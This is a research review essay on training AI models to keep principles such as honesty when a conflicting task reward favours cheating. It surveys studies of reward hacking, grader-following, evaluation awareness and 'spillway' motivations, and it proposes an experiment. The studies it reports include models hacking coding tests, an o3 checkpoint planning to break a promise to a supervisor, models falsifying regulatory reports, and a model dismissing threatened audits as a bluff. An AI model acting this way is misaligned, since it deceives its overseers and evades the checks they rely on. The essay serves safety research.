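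A different training set of only 3 million tokens worked equally well, although the model in it gave users considered advice on their ethical problems and never faced a dilemma of its own. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Misconduct was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answer to fit Anthropic's constitution.

Training on advice in conversation can therefore change how a model acts, at least when the advice explains the reasons. This result is more encouraging about transfer than those with gpt-oss-20b, but the two sets of experiments tested different things. Nothing in the training on advice rewarded blackmail, so the model only had to extend a principle to a new situation, whereas Khursheed and colleagues' models had to keep a principle despite thousands of rewarded breaches. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would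 reduce the risk of a model learning to hack in environments that encourage it.

The researchers also made a simple change to bring conversational training closer to settings where the model acts. They added definitions of unneeded tools and longer, more varied system prompts to ordinary harmlessness tasks, leaving the user's request unchanged. Models trained on a mix that included these tasks improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas.

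### From one domain to many

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report the widest transfer so far. They listed fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model then wrote conversations that tested a trait in one of twelve fields, such as law, education or health. A scientific conversation might test whether the model being trained separates measured results from assumed ones. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, and the model was rewarded for meeting them.

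The researchers replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained on ordinary data alone, using the same amount of computation. The model trained on the conversations scored better on 44 of 53 independently built tests of alignment and health, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

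In another run, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model did better on 17 of 19 tests, including several of deception and reward hacking unrelated to medicine. Its score for avoiding hacks on impossible coding tasks was 40.0%, against 13.6% for the model trained on ordinary data. If that score is the share of tasks without a hack, the model still hacked 60% of them.

The improvement depended on rewarding the traits. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. It improved significantly on seven when they rewarded the traits. This is good evidence that rewarding a principle can improve a model's behavior beyond the cases the reward covers, as the hopeful view of conflict environments requires.

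Part of the gain came with more refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. Refusals can't explain all of it, because the trained model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused. On the 16 tests built from real user traffic, the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may share underlying features with the training conversations. A test of deceptive reasoning and a conversation about truthfulness could both draw on a general tendency towards honesty, though developers who reward honesty hope to strengthen that tendency.

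These conversations only partly resemble conflict environments. Many involved competing interests or pressure from the user, but the reward scored only the trait, so the model never had to give up a separate task reward to score well on the trait. The experiment is therefore evidence about adherence rewards, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can learn from them while a competing reward favors the opposite behavior.

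Optimising for several benchmarks at once also seems to help with transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that reduced ten kinds of misconduct in small models. When the agents optimised for three to five benchmarks at once, the best method also improved a held-out benchmark for every kind of misconduct. When they optimised for a single benchmark, the result did not generalise. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, adds that the researchers did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

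### Later training that ignores the rule

Most of a commercial model's training neither rewards nor punishes any given principle. To test the effect of such training, Khursheed and colleagues did a control run, training each of their two character-trained models once on ordinary bug-fixing tasks. They restored the tests before grading so that the agent couldn't pass by editing them. The table compares the results with those after training on the hackable tasks. MASK tests whether a model will state something it believes to be false.

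| Measure | Constitution | Before | After ordinary bug-fixing | After hackable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking on Impossible-LiveCodeBench | Assigned rules | 0.5% | 0.5% | 52% |
| Hacking on Impossible-LiveCodeBench | Value-grounded rules | Below 6.4% | 6.4% | 13% |
| Lying on MASK | Assigned rules | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.4% |
| Lying on MASK | Value-grounded rules | 18.2% | 22.7% | 20.0% |

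Training on ordinary bug-fixing barely changed the hack rate on Impossible-LiveCodeBench and lowered it on Impossible-SWEbench, so the rule about evaluations held when the reward didn't oppose it. The rule about honesty held less well, as both models lied more after this training than before it, and one lied more than it did after training on the hackable tasks. With only one run per model, the increase may be noise, but it is a reason not to assume that a principle is unaffected by training when the reward is unrelated to it.

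The two preferences also held up differently when the researchers ran a version of the harm experiment with harmless requests in place of the rewritten harmful ones. Afterwards the models still chose the listed cheese 90.0–99.7% of the time, but they chose the American option between 18.8% and 89.0% of the time. Training on everyday requests may reward even-handedness between countries while having no bearing on cheese, in which case it was neutral towards the cheese preference and worked mildly against the American one. Developers could likewise be wrong to believe that their later training is neutral towards honesty, since rewarding confident, finished-looking answers favours overstatement.

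Khursheed and colleagues cite Schoen and colleagues, who found in 2025 that the effects of OpenAI and Apollo Research's anti-scheming training weakened only slightly under further capabilities training. By contrast, the effects of training on documents alone tended to disappear in OpenAI's midtraining experiments.

Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning, and the other three had first trained on documents about Anthropic's constitution. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that target harmlessness. Alignment kept improving during this stage, and the advantage from the documents lasted. But the tasks rewarded much the same conduct that the documents described, so the test doesn't show whether the benefit would last under rewards that conflict with that conduct, or even under rewards unrelated to it.

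Jagadeesh and colleagues directly opposed the beneficial traits they had trained by fine-tuning models to give bad medical advice. They compared how far scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a model trained on those traits and in one that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

| Test | Fall in the model without reinforcement learning | Fall in the model trained on the traits |
|---|---|---|
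| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

In the two health tests, where the fine-tuning directly rewarded bad advice, the trained model did only slightly better. In the other three tests, its scores fell much less. Similarly, gpt-oss-20b learned to hack in coding sessions but kept part of its rule in short written tasks. In both cases, earlier training did little to protect the behaviour that later training worked against, but did more to keep the damage from spreading to other behaviour.

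When Khursheed and colleagues cite this comparison, they describe the other model as having used the same amount of computation, but overlook that it had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues say their result may therefore reflect a general effect of long reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour harder to change whichever traits it rewards.

### Rewarding the rule where the temptation is

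These results fit a fairly simple account. An update changes a model most on tasks like the one that produced it. A principle can spread to new tasks when nothing in them rewards breaking it. When breaking it earns more reward on some kind of task, every update from that task pushes against the principle there, and any support from training on other tasks has less effect there.

GRPO makes this worse for a rule that the model already follows in conversation. A constitution question produces no update if the judge gives every answer the same high score, while a coding task in which only a few attempts hack successfully produces a strong update towards hacking. Adding more constitution questions of the same kind would not help, because the model has little left to learn from them. The judge may draw finer distinctions between good answers, but those distinctions may have nothing to do with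 cheating in code.

Developers could instead reward the rule inside the coding tasks, as a conflict environment does. Some evidence suggests that this would work on those tasks. When MacDiarmid and colleagues used a penalty to discourage hacking in the same coding environments, the model's scores on tests of wider misalignment did not get worse. In *Steering RL Training*, penalising hacks and leaving them out of the updates both reduced hacking when the monitor detecting the hacks was always correct. Neither experiment began with a model that had learned a principle in conversation, so they don't show whether a reward in coding tasks would revive that principle or teach a separate habit.

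Khursheed and colleagues suggest that their constitution training might have worked better in multi-step coding tasks, or with a larger share of the text, but they tested neither. Their closest experiment was in the harm setting, where they applied the constitution judge to harmless requests in the same mathematical form as the harmful ones. After 60 steps, models with the assigned rules gave harmful answers 19–32% of the time, compared with 57–59% for models with the bare rules. Models with the value-grounded rules ranged from 24% to 70%. Matching the form of the task helped with the assigned rules but barely helped with the value-grounded ones. But harmless requests contain no temptation, so the constitution reward still never applied to the choice that the other reward was corrupting.

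Developers would also have to cover enough of the tasks. Suppose that a share *m* of hackable tasks carries an adherence reward *A* for honest work and nothing for a hack. In the rest, a hack earns 1 and honest work earns nothing. A model that can't tell the tasks apart earns *mA* on average by being honest and 1 − *m* by hacking, so honesty earns more when

*m* > 1/(1 + *A*)

With a reward of 1.1, as in the report tool, the developers would have to cover about 48% of the hackable tasks. A reward of 3 would reduce this to 25%. If they covered only 10%, the reward would have to be more than 9.

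Under standard GRPO, developers can't make up for low coverage by raising the reward for honesty, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A group with four hacks and four honest attempts gets advantages of +1 and −1 whether the reward for honesty is 1.1 or 9. The covered and uncovered tasks then push the model equally hard in opposite directions, so honesty increases only if developers cover more than half of the hackable tasks. They could leave out the division, as Bottman and Oblomkov did, or find and repair more of those tasks. This calculation assumes that the model can't recognise the covered tasks.

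Some researchers accept that training will reinforce hacks and try to limit the effect afterwards. *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* describes training a model to have two motives, to do what its developers intend and to get a high score on the current task. Developers can easily satisfy the second. The post reports early results in which this training reduced hacking at test time even though reinforcement learning had rewarded hacking. A model trained this way would not have kept the rule during training, but the researchers hope the score, which developers control, would remain the motive for its hacking.

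## Whether the model keeps the principle or follows the grader

A model can acquire a motive to score well without anyone intending it. Rewarding models for keeping the principle when it lowers their task reward can't distinguish a model with this motive from one that would keep the principle whatever the grader rewarded. Both earn the same reward for the same honest report, and wherever they would act differently, the grader rewards the model that follows the grader.

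*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is the full paper on the work that supplied the coin example. To look for the difference between keeping a principle and following the grader, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader. A model that keeps promises on principle should still keep them after it comes to believe that the grader prefers finished work.

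A model is called reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, since a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" may have no notion of a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave impeccably under a good grader. The definition covers models that value approval for its own sake and models that want it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

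### Teaching a model opposite beliefs

The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented memos, articles and papers that treat a claim as true, to teach the model what the grader rewards. They didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may think such a statement is a test. In one transcript, a model sided with the users because it thought graders would reward that. The documents never showed a model acting on the grader's preference, because the model could have imitated that behaviour.

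Their first version taught one preference at a time and failed. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law requires a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law and adopted the style. A model that starts doing what the grader likes may likewise believe that users want the same thing. The researchers therefore taught two copies of each model opposite conflicts. In one copy's documents the grader prefers a feature *f* and another authority prefers its opposite, and in the other copy's documents they swap sides. If *R* is how often a copy's work shows the feature, the gap is

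Δ = logit *R*(grader prefers *f*) − logit *R*(grader prefers the opposite), where logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The logit keeps the measure sensitive when a rate is close to 0 or 1.

The main tests used style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the result for the version trained to please users was less clear, as it leaned slightly towards the grader, like the original model.

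They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

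### Broken promises

Another pair of beliefs concerned honesty. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and the leadership demands honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership demands finishing the task at all costs. Each copy then faced a coding task that it needed a file-editing tool to finish, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use the tool. The table compares the observed rates with what a model would do if it followed each of four simple rules.

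| Rule or model | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Do what the grader rewards | Always | Never |
| Do what leadership wants | Never | Always |
| Keep promises | Never | Never |
| Finish the task | Always | Always |
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

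On the log-odds scale, the gap is about 0.75 at the early checkpoint and 4.2 at the late one. If the model had followed one of the four rules in each attempt, it would have followed the grader in 16–40% of attempts at the early checkpoint and 78–87% at the late one. It would have kept the promise under either belief in 36–60% of attempts at the early checkpoint and 4–13% at the late one. These ranges are rough because the model's motives are mixed in real attempts.

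In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late model recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that its grader would check the tests, and planned to make the promise and break it. It wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement."

When the models believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one (9% against 24%). Developers who tested them only under that belief would have judged the late checkpoint more honest. Conflict environments carry this risk because an adherence reward creates the same belief. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may keep its promises only because it infers that its honesty is being graded, and may stop when the oversight changes or it realises that nobody is watching.

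On a second task, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports, the difference between the beliefs was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tests. The average gap in favour of the grader on one style feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so the training seems to have taught them something broader than those hacks. Faulty tasks that reward cheating may therefore make a model attend more to its grader everywhere, including in conflict environments.

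The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and the tasks were mostly short programming problems. The researchers had to adjust the documents extensively before the method worked, and models didn't always recall the new beliefs on complex tasks. A gap of zero could therefore mean that the model ignores its grader or that the fine-tuning failed. The documents may also have changed more than the beliefs they targeted, although this would not easily explain why the same procedure had a larger effect at later checkpoints.

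### An instruction and a stray hint

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler experiment on o3 checkpoints. The prompt contains a direct instruction about what to output and a field hinting that the grader rewards an odd number, which would violate the instruction. The task is deliberately bare so that the model has no reason to wonder whether a fictional scenario is real.

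The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one, but not when the researchers renamed the field "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying a conspicuous number. During training, it became more responsive to fields called "score" or "grade". It also followed a hint written in an obscure programming language, which it decoded step by step in its reasoning. Some runs followed the hint even when the prompt said this would be misaligned and unwanted.

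The researchers then told the model that auditors would check some percentage of answers, and in some runs it kept following the hint even when an audit was almost certain. They also told it that a human would read its reasoning after any violation, and in some runs it decided this was probably a bluff because the dataset was too large for anyone to review. This is a problem for the random audits described earlier, which deter cheating only if the model believes they will happen. But the model had only been told about these checks, and one that had lost reward in real audits during training might take the threats more seriously.

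The released o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint, and readers of the post disagreed about why. One argued that safety training had reduced the behaviour mostly for the right reasons, and that a model with hidden long-term aims would be unlikely to reveal them through such a crude trick. A contributor to the research replied that the released model had partly learned to recognise traps, and that nobody could yet tell whether it pursued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

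OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) gives figures for the same lineage. Metagaming is its term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. The late checkpoint falsified the regulatory reports in 95.2% of runs and metagamed in 54.9%. After the remaining training, the released model falsified them in 0.7% and metagamed in 2.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming hardly changed, falling from 62.1% to 58.3%. The released model may have become honest for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader, and OpenAI says it can't yet tell which. Højmark and colleagues' method could help, since a released model that still followed the grader should start falsifying reports again once it believed the grader would reward it.

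### Recognising an evaluation

A model that recognises a test can behave well in it whatever it does elsewhere. Developers have mostly checked for such recognition by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute that undermines this method. When the institute asked afterwards whether an interaction had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of runs, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

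To study silent recognition, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was in an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They tested ten linear probes and two newer kinds of tool, and none could reliably predict the symbol from the network's activations at 11 points in the input, reasoning and answer, all before the symbol appeared. The symbol is an imperfect label, because the model seems to have reacted mainly to questions that look like exams. It added the symbol to 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but to only 0.2% in a test of agents in workplace dilemmas, where the original model had voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 13.5% of cases.

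A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of evaluations sometimes made it more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. In almost every model tested in *Value Leakage* (2026), a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced the bias introduced by the model's own values. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap (a difference in behaviour between settings) of more than 1%. When Knecht and colleagues added remarks about being tested to open models' reasoning, or removed them, the models' answers changed little or not at all. The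 effect evidently varies by model, so a developer would have to measure it for the model in question.

Good results on planted conflicts are therefore ambiguous, and training on them may add to the problem. In a talk published as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that some of the alignment training his team did with OpenAI had at least doubled the model's awareness of evaluations. Højmark and colleagues add that this alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

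### What the sceptics and the defenders conclude

Sceptics think an adherence reward may teach a model to look harder for what the grader rewards. Suppose half of the hackable tasks in a training run give 1.1 for honesty and nothing for a hack, and the other half give 1 for a hack and nothing for honesty. A model that is always honest earns 0.55 on average, and one that always hacks earns 0.5. A model that works out which grader is scoring it earns 1.05. Training would favour that model over the honest one, even though the developers added the reward to encourage honesty.

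Defenders can use the same arithmetic to argue for bringing the rewards into line with the principle on as many tasks as possible. If the developers covered 90% of hackable tasks, the honest model would earn 0.99 and the one that reads the grader 1.09. At full coverage both would earn 1.1, and a model would gain nothing by thinking about the grader. It would then matter less whether the model follows the principle or the grader. A commenter on *Models may behave differently in graded episodes: a tirade* suggests that this already explains much of the good behaviour of coding agents. When graders apply many criteria and the prompts look like real use, the model can't easily guess what will be rewarded, so the easiest way to do well is to serve the user.

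The defence is convincing for well-graded tasks, but at full coverage training can no longer remove a tendency to follow the grader that the model already had. Nothing keeps such a model acting as its developers intended when no grader is present, or when it thinks none is. With a flawed grader, it will pursue whatever looks right to the grader. Developers most need honesty on work they can't check, where they are also least able to ensure that the grader agrees with the principle.

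The post argues that many bad habits of current models are reflexes that training instilled and that persist even when the context shows they no longer serve a purpose. One of the researchers behind the contrastive-belief experiment objected that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The post's author accepted the experiment but maintained that the behaviour depends on context. The distinction matters for conflict environments because a reflex can persist without reward. An agent that reports contradictory tests by reflex would still report them after the reward stopped, but it would be following one of the narrower rules discussed earlier, which might not help in a new kind of conflict.

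### Giving the motive a harmless outlet

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes a third response, which is to accept that flawed training will produce some reward-seeking and to choose its form in advance. The name refers to the channel that lets excess water past a dam. Before reinforcement learning, developers would teach the model to seek a high score on its current task and to believe what they tell it about scoring. When the model hacked a faulty test, training would then strengthen this known motive instead of a more dangerous one. In use, developers would tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. With that motive satisfied, its other motives, which the developers hope are good, would decide its behaviour.

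Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such a model to a dog. A hungry dog obeys for food while the trainer can see it, but has less reason to obey when it is out of sight or has found a spilled bag of food. Feeding the dog removes its need to cheat, but a dog that isn't hungry may do nothing useful, or may pursue something worse that hunger had suppressed.

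*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* describes the first experiment, which used Llama 3.3 70B and programming problems in which one test contained an error. The researchers trained the model on documents about a fictional assistant with the score motive, then on 200 examples of that assistant hacking because it wanted the score. They then ran reinforcement learning on 93 problems, with prompts saying that the score was still open. On ten new problems, where the prompt guaranteed the score, the model hacked about 10% of the time. A model trained without the 200 examples hacked about 100% of the time.

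| Training | Hacking at test time |
|---|---|
| Score motive, documents and examples | About 10% |
| Score motive, documents only | About 100% |
| Prompt that invites hacking in general | About 50% |
| Prompt that names the exact hack | About 0% |

The score motive did better than the general prompt in the comparison, but the models trained with prompts had no preparatory training. The examples also showed the same hack that reinforcement learning later rewarded, whereas real developers seldom know the hacks in advance. When its score was open, the trained model hacked even sound, simple problems that the fictional assistant would have solved, so it had not learned the motive as described.

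The proposal works only if the model keeps the principle alongside its desire for a high score, and Redwood Research concedes that this desire might displace the principle. A model that wants a high score would also answer honestly in conflict environments to get one, so training on them would teach it little about honesty. If both methods worked, however, they would complement each other, because training in conflict environments would instill the principle and guaranteeing the score would let the model act on it. Guaranteeing the score is also a good test for the principle, because neither choice then earns the model a higher score.

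### A test that would decide

To find out what a model learns from being rewarded for keeping a principle when doing so lowers its task reward, developers would have to train it on one kind of conflict and test it on others. They might train it on coding tasks with faulty tests, let it report the faults through a separate channel, and give it an adherence reward for honest failures and true reports. They would need several comparison groups to show that any change comes from the adherence reward.

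| Group | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The starting model | Shows how honest the model already was |
| Training on sound coding tasks, for the same number of updates | Accounts for the general effects of more training |
| Faulty tests, with an adherence reward for honest work | The method under test |
| Faulty tests, with reports rewarded at random at the same average rate, true or false | Separates rewarding honesty from rewarding the act of reporting |
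| A model trained on purpose to please its grader | Shows whether the tests can detect grader-following at all |

The fourth group adapts the lottery that *Honesty Is a Race* used to separate the effect of a checker from that of the payment.

The tests should vary the kind of conflict and the grader's preference separately. A model that has learned a narrower rule should behave differently when the kind of conflict changes, and a model that follows the grader should behave differently when the grader's preference changes. A model that has learned the principle should keep to it in both cases. The table gives these predictions, using "report faulty tests through the channel" as the narrower rule.

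| Test | Learned the principle | Learned the narrower rule | Follows the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty coding test, grader rewards honesty | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| Same, without a report channel | Fails the test and mentions the fault | May special-case | Honest |
| Faulty coding test, nobody grading | Honest | Honest | No clear prediction |
| Faulty coding test, grader openly prefers the hack | Honest | Honest | Special-cases |
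| Disappointing research result, grader rewards honesty | Honest | Same as the starting model | Honest |
| Disappointing research result, grader prefers impressive findings | Honest | Same as the starting model | Overstates |

Testing the model without reward is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that follows the grader has nothing to follow there and may act out of habit. A grader that rewards breaking the principle gives a sharper contrast, but the developers' wishes must stay the same in that test. If they also asked for the hack, an honest model could write it openly without deceiving anyone.

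Each test also has to rule out explanations other than the model's motives. If it's unclear from the prompt whether the specification or the tests take priority, a model that special-cases may have misunderstood, so the instructions need one clear meaning. The materials shouldn't give the model both the hack and an excuse for it, because it might then be following a suggestion. The scenario shouldn't be so contrived that the model treats it as a puzzle. The contrary-grader test is hard to keep from seeming contrived, because models are rarely told in real prompts that the grader prefers cheating. Developers could run that test twice, once with the preference in the prompt and once with it taught through documents, and be suspicious of any result that appears in only one version.

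Three training runs for each of the four trained groups, plus the starting model, would give 13 models. Fine-tuning a separate copy of each model for each of the two beliefs would take 26 copies, fewer than the 36 that Højmark and colleagues made for a single checkpoint. With 300 attempts in each test, chance could produce a difference of about eight percentage points between two groups. The variation between training runs is probably larger, as Khursheed and colleagues' hacking results suggest, so three runs per group is a minimum.

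A limited search found no published study that ran the whole test, though several cover parts of it. Højmark and colleagues varied the grader's preference, but their models had not been trained with rewards for keeping a principle at the expense of task reward. *Honesty Is a Race* rewarded honest verdicts and included the lottery, but it tested models on the same kinds of puzzles and functions it used in training. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good conduct and found improvement on new kinds of task, but their training had no competing task reward and their tests had no grader that openly preferred the opposite conduct.
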